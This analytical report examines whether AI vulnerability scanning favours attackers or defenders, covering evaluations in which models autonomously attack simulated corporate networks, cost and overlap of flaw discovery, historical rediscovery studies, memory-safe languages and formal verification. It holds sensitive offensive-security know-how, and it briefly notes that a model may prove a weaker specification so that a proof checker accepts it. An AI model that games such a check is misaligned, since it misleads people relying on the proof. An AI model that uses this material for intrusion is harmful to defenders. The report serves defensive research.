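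This looks like the fuzzing curve, and the explanation may be similar. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens models need for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Each larger budget lets models complete longer tasks, much as more fuzzing finds rarer flaws. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

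However, these tests count solved tasks, and every task has a solution. A scan of real software may be looking for flaws that aren't there. The AISI results support the claim that costs also rise steeply for language models, but they don't show how many new flaws would be found in Firefox or Linux by doubling the computation again.

It is also unclear where the curve flattens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's data on 71 short tasks and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Results were more mixed on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

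In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on this network. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit and would probably benefit from more tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version of the model levelled off within 100 million tokens, at a high average still short of full completion. They counted a model as having levelled off if the slope of its progress curve at the limit was less than one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared, had also levelled off, probably because it was not capable enough to go further. The other three were still improving.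 This comparison covers only one simulated network, with five attempts per model, so it can't establish at what point longer runs stop helping.

The test networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. On a real network, a longer run gives security staff more time to notice the intruder, so extra tokens might help an attacker less than they did in the tests. The risk of being noticed matters less when an attacker is looking for flaws in a copy of a program, because they can do that in private.

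### Better models and longer runs

A better model can achieve more with the same number of tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version AISI tested first, and both had up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the size of the improvement, but the first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of it than a higher score on The Last Ones, which some models could already complete.

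By December 2026 AISI had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation. A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. Even so, someone relying on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have gained more by switching to GPT-6.2 Astra than by paying for many more attempts.

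On the 71 short tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, succeeded more reliably and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A defender who has scanned a program with the best model might therefore still learn something from scanning it with an older or different one.

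*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to perform equally well. This estimate is not specific to security. For models from every period the paper studied, performance also levelled off beyond some amount of computation, so a weaker model cannot always catch up by running longer.

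In tests outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between parallel runs helped most with answering questions and least with tasks in which a model works step by step in an environment that its own actions change. Breaking into a network is more like the step-by-step tasks, because an attacker who starts again loses whatever access the last attempt gained. Scanning a large program is easier to divide, since different runs can read different parts of the code, though every run may miss a flaw that depends on two distant parts.

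### Cheap models and repeated scans

If small models could find the same flaws as the most expensive ones, attackers and defenders could both afford to search much more. AISLE based its claim about small models on a test described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which Fort isolated the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight models. All eight detected the main FreeBSD flaw, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters, the learned numbers inside a model, to process each token. It cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 per million for Mythos Preview just to read them.

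Critics objected to how much help the models had received. AISLE had acknowledged giving the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints about what to consider. One participant in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that AISLE's models recognised flawed code in 18 of 18 tests but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model with those error rates would flag all ten along with more than 6,600 sound ones, and a person or a better system would still have to sort through them.

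David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test. They gave three models the source files containing six flaws that they had linked to Mythos Preview, without hints about what was wrong. The files ranged from about 500 to 4,500 lines. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and six of the 54 attempts identified the right one. GPT-5.5 made five of the six correct identifications, at a total cost of about $61. The open model Kimi K2 cost $3.50 and found none. The other correct identification came from a model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025.

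This is good evidence that recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole file. It is weaker evidence about what cheap models can do now, since Kimi K2 was also more than a year behind the best open models of late 2026. David and Gervais limited each stage of an attempt to 15 minutes, so longer runs might have found more. At least one failed attempt was not a false alarm, because GPT-5.5 reported a different Mythos-linked flaw in the same file.

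AISLE mainly argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model. A good system can pick out suspicious code, supply context and filter the results, and this answers part of the criticism. AISLE later claimed that, using widely available models, it could match Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws in some of the most hardened software, but it did not claim to match it at writing exploits. The company told Axios (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026) that it combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained further. AISLE sells such systems, so it benefits if customers accept the argument, although the maintainers of the software have confirmed its findings.

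AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. An attempt on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Claude, and extra attempts don't help if they all stop at the same obstacle. Cheap models may already be good enough at finding flaws to matter. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used Kimi K3, an open model, to find new vulnerabilities in real software.

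Repeated scans of the same program are more direct evidence of whether flaws are running out, but their results conflict. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data that many other programs rely on, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Either few flaws remained, or the model missed much the same kinds of flaws as the earlier scanners.

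Fort reports in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had scanned it and its maintainers had fixed the showcased flaw. The later finds in Firefox also came from a different system after a strong model had scanned the code. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the supply of flaws is finite but argues that it is nowhere near exhausted, and notes that years of continuous fuzzing did not find every flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. None of these cases held the model, the budget and the version of the code constant, so they can't show how much another run of the same model would have found.

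### Which side can use the extra computation

Defenders have good reasons to spend more than any single attacker. They have the source code, which attackers may lack unless the program is open source. They need to cover only their own program, they have the right to fix it, and one fix can protect millions of users. The fuzzing curve shows how valuable it is to outspend the attacker.

Suppose again that each doubling of effort reveals ten more flaws. A defender searches first and repairs every flaw they find, and an attacker then searches independently with the same tool. If the attacker puts in as much effort as the defender, their combined effort is twice the defender's, so the attacker should find ten flaws that the defender missed. In general, an attacker who puts in *a* times the defender's effort can expect to find 10 × log₂(1 + *a*) such flaws.

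| Attacker's effort compared with the defender's | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.1 |
| One tenth | 1.4 |
| Equal | 10 |
| Ten times | 35 |
| One hundred times | 67 |

When both sides spend the same amount, the attacker finds ten flaws, whatever the amount, which matches Anderson's balance. If the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker, the number falls to 1.4. If the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender, it rises only to 35, and a limited supply of flaws could make it lower. Extra computation therefore seems to help a defender who is already ahead more than an attacker who is trying to catch up, although the calculation leaves out exploits, slow repairs and differences in skill.

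Attackers can avoid that contest by choosing another target. In the earlier cost example, $10.24 million pays for a very deep search of one program or a first scan of 1,024 different ones. The first scans will usually find more, and perhaps nobody has searched those programs before. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. The paper describes this measure as most relevant to groups with limited money that attack many systems and don't need to succeed against any particular one. If an attack costs $50 to try and works on one target in twenty, each success costs $1,000. The 95% failure rate wouldn't protect against such a group if a successful attack were worth more than that.

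Attackers can also tell when to stop, because they can test whether an exploit works. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work in this way. Defenders, however, have to decide when to stop paying for scans without knowing whether any flaws remain.

Defenders also have to deal with everything their scans report. In the cost model of Pesoli and colleagues, the cost of each confirmed flaw is the total cost of scanning and checking, divided by the number of genuine reports. Suppose a scan costs $10,000 and produces 1,000 reports, each of which costs $100 to check, and 10% are genuine. Each confirmed flaw then costs $1,100. Making the scan free would reduce that only to $1,000, but raising the share of genuine reports to 20% would reduce it to $550. A defender in this position should spend extra computation on better checking before paying for a longer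 search. Repair and release add further costs, and Pesoli and colleagues, much like Sistany, expect these later stages to be the main constraint. An attacker also needs to check reports, but can ignore the doubtful ones and doesn't have to repair anything.

Some defensive work gains little from larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared hacking puzzles with investigations of past attacks, in which a model searches a company's records to work out what happened. DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate on the puzzles rose from 76% to 86% when the spending limit per puzzle was raised from $0.80 to $2.10. In the investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Success in the investigations depended more on choosing the right searches than on how much the model spent. The investigation exercise was old and public,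 and some models could answer parts of it from memory, so its scores may be too high. The exercise did not test finding or repairing flaws, but the results suggest that a company can't count on a larger AI budget to work out what an intruder did.

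## Long-run records of how flaws survive, recur and disappear

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that repairs reduce the number of flaws in a program and that attackers and defenders sometimes find the same flaws. Researchers measured both effects long before AI scanning, using records kept by software projects and one private group of exploit writers. Most of these records end by 2020, so they cover a period when people and simpler tools searched for flaws.

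### Whether old code runs out of flaws

Rescorla found no reliable decline in reported flaws, but the database he used often did not show when a flaw had first entered a program. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each flaw back through the stored history of the OpenBSD source code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If even those developers' repairs had not changed the rate at which old flaws turned up, Rescorla's pessimism would presumably apply to less careful projects too.

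The study followed the code from the version released in May 1998 through 14 later releases, until November 2005. In that time people reported 140 flaws, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the 1998 code. Old code produced about as many flaws as its size would suggest, since at least 61% of the lines in the last release had not changed since 1998.

Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap. But the decline was slow. The median original flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the 1998 release, and the true figure is higher if many flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

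Ozment and Schechter also tried seven mathematical models of how failures become rarer as people repair a system, but only one fitted the data well. It estimated that reports of original flaws came about every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two thirds of the total. The estimate of two thirds is less reliable than the decline. In a model of this type, reports keep slowing down but never stop, much as in Anderson's K/t rule, so the data do not establish a firm total.

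The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded how hard people were searching. If researchers lost interest in OpenBSD after 2001, reports would have fallen even if many flaws remained. If more people were searching, the flaws were running out faster than the figures suggest. Ozment and Schechter also had to count some bundles of repairs from outside suppliers as single flaws, which may have exaggerated the decline. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 must have been present but unreported for most of the study period.

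The other 53 flaws came from code that developers had added or changed after the starting point. People therefore found about three newer flaws for every five original ones, though they had had little time to find mistakes in the newest code. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of code changed in a release and the number of flaws introduced, but they compared only eight releases and could easily have missed one.

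In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They collected data on 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code fell over time, but in newly written code it rose and fell unpredictably. Shi and colleagues concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that their developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

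Part of the measured improvement may arise because people have had less time to search recent releases. They had more than 20 years to find the flaws in a release from 1998, but only about a year for one from 2019. Shi and colleagues accept that their figures for the latest releases may be too low for this reason. A record of known flaws can also miss many that remain. Mozilla later repaired 271 flaws in Firefox after a search by Mythos Preview, equal to about a year and a half of discoveries at the study's average rate. The historical studies are therefore good evidence that people ran out of flaws they knew how to find, but much weaker evidence of how many flaws remained for a better searcher.

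### How long secret flaws stay secret

Reports to a software maker can't show how long a flaw lasts when its finder tells nobody. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws on rare access to the records of a private group that found flaws and wrote exploits for them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

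Ablon and Bogart estimated from the 127 exploits with reliable dates that a flaw remained secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for no more than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Writing a working exploit took a median of only 22 days, so a few weeks of work could produce an exploit that stayed usable for years.

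A flaw's lifespan did not clearly depend on its type, the operating system it affected or whether the source code was public, though the sample was too small to rule out such effects. Flaws the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart suggested that buyers who want a long-lasting exploit might do better to find the flaw themselves.

Some flaws disappeared without anyone discovering them, because programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. Those flaws remain only in older versions. Other flaws will last as long as the software does, even if defenders find them, because nobody maintains it any more.

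To measure overlap, Ablon and Bogart divided the record into periods and calculated what share of the flaws the group held became public because someone else found them. The share was 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years. The yearly figures varied widely. The study suggests that overlap was low because private exploit writers looked for different flaws from public researchers and used different methods. Fuzzing, for example, often turns up different mistakes from those people find by reading code.

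Clary (2017) noted in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the sample was small and the group might be unusual. A more serious problem is that RAND measured how often flaws became public. A spy agency that keeps the flaws it finds secret also wants to know how often a rival has secretly found the same ones, and RAND's data would not include those discoveries. The true overlap could therefore be higher than RAND's figure. But Clary also pointed out that rival agencies may have different targets and search different software, in which case the overlap could be lower.

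### How often two people report the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated how often flaws are rediscovered, using the records of four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. They used only flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, where they also included those of medium severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
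|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the study, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* covered in July 2017, put the rate at 15–20% a year. Herr and colleagues rechecked the records in response to critics and found that some apparent duplicates in Chrome came from Google's automated fuzzing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person sending several reports. After they removed these, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

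Even the corrected rates probably miss many rediscoveries. Once a maker publishes a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries mostly go uncounted. Attackers who find a flaw have no reason to report it. Projects also keep incomplete records. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Other errors inflate the count, because researchers hoping for a reward occasionally submit the same flaw under several names.

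In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. A new tool or a published idea may have led several people to the same part of the code at once, in which case their discoveries were not fully independent.

### Why the two estimates differ

The gap between the studies is largest over short periods. RAND found that less than 1% of flaws became public within 90 days, but within three months someone else had reported 9.5% of the flaws in Chrome and 20.2% of those in Android.

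The studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's group kept those it could turn into working exploits, while Herr and colleagues included many that may never have been exploited. The most valuable flaws may also be harder to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades. The studies also covered different software. About 60% of RAND's flaws were in products with private source code, mostly Microsoft's, whereas all four projects in the other study publish their code.

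They also measured different events. Herr and colleagues counted any second report of a flaw, including one from Google's own testing system. Many people search Chrome for flaws, partly because Google pays for reports. If each of 100 independent searchers has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%, even though any two of them would rarely both find it. A duplicate rate of 12.7% therefore doesn't mean that 12.7% of the flaws known to the American government, for example, would also be known to the Chinese government.

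Herr and colleagues thought RAND's figure was too low even after allowing for these differences. But both estimates could be roughly right for the flaws they cover. RAND's is the better guide to exploits that a skilled group has chosen and kept secret, while the Harvard study's is better for serious flaws in popular open-source software.

Neither is close to the rediscovery rate that Rescorla's test would require in most cases. Reporting a flaw passes the test only if secret attacks would do more than (1 − *r*) / *r* times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication, where *r* is the chance of rediscovery. That threshold is almost seven times at 12.7%, and one and a half times at RAND's 14-year figure of 40%. The case for reporting a flaw therefore depends heavily on how long the flaw would otherwise stay in use, and becomes stronger if AI makes rediscovery more likely.

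### Whether AI makes people find the same flaws

Ablon and Bogart attributed low overlap to different people using different methods. That reason applies less once everyone can run the same few AI models. By spring 2026, maintainers of widely used software were complaining about duplicate reports.

In April, Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaws while the details were still secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), a senior Linux developer, replied that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was also getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to adopt a fix. Others in the discussion proposed treating any flaw that a language model finds as already public.

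In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that the kernel's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes his complaint about "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) adds that maintainers were sorting through duplicates in time they needed for repairs.

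The only number in these accounts comes from *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026). Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project received more than one report of "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws. The false reports showed no such overlap, and each seemed to be wrong in a different way. If this is also true of other projects, a second independent report is some evidence that a flaw is real.

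The estimate of one third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it's informal, covers only one project and may include less serious flaws. Bugcrowd's rate for some grades of flaw was already 28.1% before language models could do this work. More people are also searching now, which increases duplicates even if each pair of searchers overlaps no more than before. The maintainers' reports are good evidence that duplicates have become common, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from models making similar discoveries.

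One small piece of evidence suggests that separate searches find many of the same flaws. The maintainers of dnsmasq, a program that helps devices look up internet addresses, fixed six flaws in a single release. OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, independently flagged faulty code matching four of them. Six flaws in one program are too few to estimate a general rate of overlap.

The benchmark by David and Gervais, in which three models looked for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, suggests that models of different strength overlap much less in the flaws they find. Four of the six correct answers were for the same flaw, in the FreeBSD code that checks who is making a request. GPT-5.5 found it in all three attempts and the Claude model in one. GPT-5.5 also found a flaw in FFmpeg in two of its three attempts. No model found any of the other four flaws when looking for them.

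The mistake behind the FreeBSD flaw was visible in one place. Several of the other flaws involved code that looked reasonable on its own and went wrong only in combination with something elsewhere. The models usually settled too early on another suspicious piece of code. They reported 53 suspected flaws in total, most of which did not match the ones David and Gervais were looking for. The benchmark did not measure how often different models reported the same unmatched flaws, which would have tested overlap more directly.

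The maintainers' reports and the benchmark are compatible if AI leads more people to find the same flaws, but mainly the easier ones. Many people with ordinary models would then report the same easy flaws within days, so an attacker couldn't expect to keep them secret for long. A harder flaw might still stay secret for years if finding it takes a stronger model, a much larger budget or an unusual method. RAND's average of 6.9 years may no longer describe the typical secret flaw, even if the longest-lived ones survive as long as before.

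### Removing a whole bug class

Fixing flaws one at a time doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistakes again. Shi and colleagues found that the developers of OpenBSD and Firefox made similar mistakes, especially in handling memory. For instance, a program may write more data than fits in the space reserved for it and overwrite whatever comes next. Both programs rely heavily on the programming languages C and C++, which leave most memory management to the programmer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check memory use automatically and reject most code that could cause such errors.

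Google has tested this approach on Android, its operating system for phones. From about 2019, it wrote more and more of the system's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Google's security team reported that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

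Google says this worked without rewriting the old code because most flaws are in code that somebody has recently written or changed, while older code improves as people find and fix its mistakes. It estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. This fits the slow decline in OpenBSD, and it means that if new flaws are prevented, the number of old ones falls over time. But the estimate, like the earlier studies, counts only flaws that people had found. AI scans that find decades-old flaws suggest that old code may be less safe than it looked.

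In November 2025, Google reported that Android contained about five million lines of Rust and that it had found only one potential memory flaw in them, which it fixed before release. Android's C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because its code is newer and people have had less time to examine it. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks where they need to. Even so, the difference is more than a thousandfold, which is too large for these factors to fully explain.

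Removing a class of bugs limits what attackers can find in a way that more scanning cannot. Suppose a program would have had 100 flaws, 70 of them memory errors, and attacker and defender each independently find 90% of the flaws that exist. The attacker would have nine flaws that the defender missed. If the programming language had prevented all 70 memory errors, the attacker would have about three, with no extra searching by the defender. More computing power would not help the attacker find the other six, because they would not exist.

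A memory-safe program can still have other kinds of flaws. For example, it can show one customer another customer's bank statement if its programmer forgot to make it check who was asking. Ruling out such mistakes requires a precise description of what the program should and should not do.

### What a mathematical proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a description of what it should do. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Each program needs its own proof, and a small piece of software called a proof checker can confirm every step.

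The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The work took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years, which explains why few companies have tried to verify large products.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification says only that a program must return a list of names in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proof about code also can't stop an employee from giving away a password. A proof can also depend on false assumptions about the world outside the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions,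 did too. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems, caused by wrong assumptions about the software and hardware around the verified parts.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in 2026 that cheap AI scanning makes formal verification more worthwhile. As Sistany summarises the argument, a shortage of experts had protected most software. The few people who could find serious flaws worked where the market for zero-days paid best, and nobody thought other code worth the trouble. AI removes that protection, but it also lets software makers scan their code before release. Chlipala prefers proof where possible because it permanently rules out a category of flaw, while a scan finds individual examples.

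Chlipala argues that code can go unattacked for years without being secure. The long-lived secret flaws in RAND's data and the decades-old flaws that AI has since found support this view. The argument for formal verification depends more on how much labour it takes. If it still took 20 person-years for every 8,700 lines, most software makers could not practically adopt it, even with cheap scanning.

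AI may lower that cost. Language models can write proofs about programs, and the task suits them because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. A company therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, whereas it would have to trust a model that scanned the program and reported no flaws. But people still have to decide whether the specification is right. A model that cannot prove that a program meets a demanding specification may instead prove that it meets a weaker one, and the checker will accept that proof too.

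Sistany expects commercial pressure to push makers in the same direction. When part of a proof fails shortly before a release, the maker can fix the program, delay the release or weaken the specification. If it weakens the specification, the program may ship with a valid proof and the original flaw.

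## Controlled tests that compare attack with repair

To test whether an AI model is better at attacking software or repairing it, researchers can give the model the same flaw twice, once to exploit and once to fix. Historical records don't show which it is better at, because they cover how people found and fixed flaws.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far. A model may do well on a published flaw because its training data included the fix, so the researchers built five software environments around flaws with no public solution. Four contained flaws the team had investigated, including some that it had reported privately and that were still unpatched. The fifth used the team's own variant of a communication protocol.

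Seven AI systems attempted pairs of tasks built around the same flaw. They had to write a working exploit in one task and a repair in the other, with a limit of three hours each. The researchers wrote programs to score each submission from 0 to 1, rather than having other AI models grade them. A repair also had to leave the software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
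|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. But the two scores are not on the same scale, so a lower repair score may only mean that repair was the harder task. An attacker can succeed with one exploit, while a defender has to stop the attack and keep the program working. More generous partial credit for repairs could have reversed some of the smaller differences. The repair scores of zero are more informative, because no system earned even partial credit for a repair in those environments, although some attacks did.

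The environments are not a representative sample of software either. Heldt and colleagues chose programs in their own areas of expertise so that they could check the answers. They also chose AI systems that had done well in earlier security tests. In a follow-up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a single environment reversed the result. Repair scored 0.07 higher than attack on average, but 0.17 lower when they excluded environment A.

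The AI systems also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. Refusals probably don't fully explain Sol's low attack score, since a system that used OpenAI's less restricted Daybreak Blue access scored the same. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 for attack, almost the same as Opus 5, so attackers may not need a restricted model for tasks like these. The ranking is uncertain because each system had only nine or ten comparisons.

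Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 published memory flaws, where each attempt simply passed or failed.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded more often at attack than at repair, by margins that are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, but that difference could be due to chance. The newer GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more successful repairs, even though both left more than 30 flaws unrepaired. In this case, a better model helped attackers much more than defenders. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and some of the repairs may have come from memory, since these flaws and their fixes were public.

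### The AI Cyber Challenge as a baseline

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Systems built by seven teams searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that the models could not have seen them before.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched.

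DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this was the cost of each success of any kind. Proving that a flaw existed and patching it counted as two successes, so doing both cost more than $152. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, though they duplicated much of each other's work.

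The contest had no attack task. Teams proved that a flaw existed by making the program fail, which is much easier than taking control of it, so the results are a baseline for defence only. They also understate what the technology of 2025 could do. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, run under ideal conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that this fuzzer missed, largely because language models could work out complicated input formats. But the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, so a system that reliably did only the basics would have finished in the top three.

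General coding agents have since overtaken these specialised systems. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the contest's top three systems with newer models on a new set of repair tasks. The three systems properly fixed between 30% and 48% of the flaws, while OpenAI's Codex fixed 59% with one of the same models. Fixed steps that its designers had chosen for weaker models now hindered Atlantis, the winning system.

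By November 2026, agents could find and fix many planted flaws for a few dollars or less. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted new flaws in real open-source programs to create 250 tasks in eight programming languages. They told each agent what the program was for and what kind of attacker to expect, but not what was wrong, where, or how many places needed repair. The agent had an hour to block the researchers' exploits without breaking the program.

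Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of the tasks on a single attempt, at an average cost of $1.85. Gemini 4 Argon passed 65% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 58% for $0.04 an attempt. The tasks differ too much from DARPA's to compare prices directly, and planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones. Even so, a small software project could afford to run such an agent on every change to its code.

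Opus 5.5 passed 79% of the tasks at least once when given four attempts at each. A defender benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which patch is right, whereas an attacker can test each exploit to see whether it works.

### How far different models overlap

The CWE-bench results can also test the assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Over four attempts, Opus 5.5 passed 198 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 182. If their successes had been independent, Astra would have passed about 38 of the tasks that Opus failed, but it passed only 17 of them.

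An agent has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so in at least 17 of the 250 tasks (7%), an attacker with Astra could have found a flaw that a defender with Opus had failed to find or repair. The true number could be higher, because an attacker can use a flaw without knowing how to fix it. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, overlap between the flaws each side finds helps the defender.

The same overlap makes it less useful to combine models. Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and a third leading model, Muse Wonder, together passed 226 tasks, compared with 198 for Opus alone. All three failed the same 24 tasks. If their failures had been independent, they would have had only two or three in common. Some tasks are probably hard for every current model. Defenders can miss fewer vulnerabilities by scanning with several models, but the improvement is smaller than the models' separate scores suggest.

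### Repairs that leave the flaw in place

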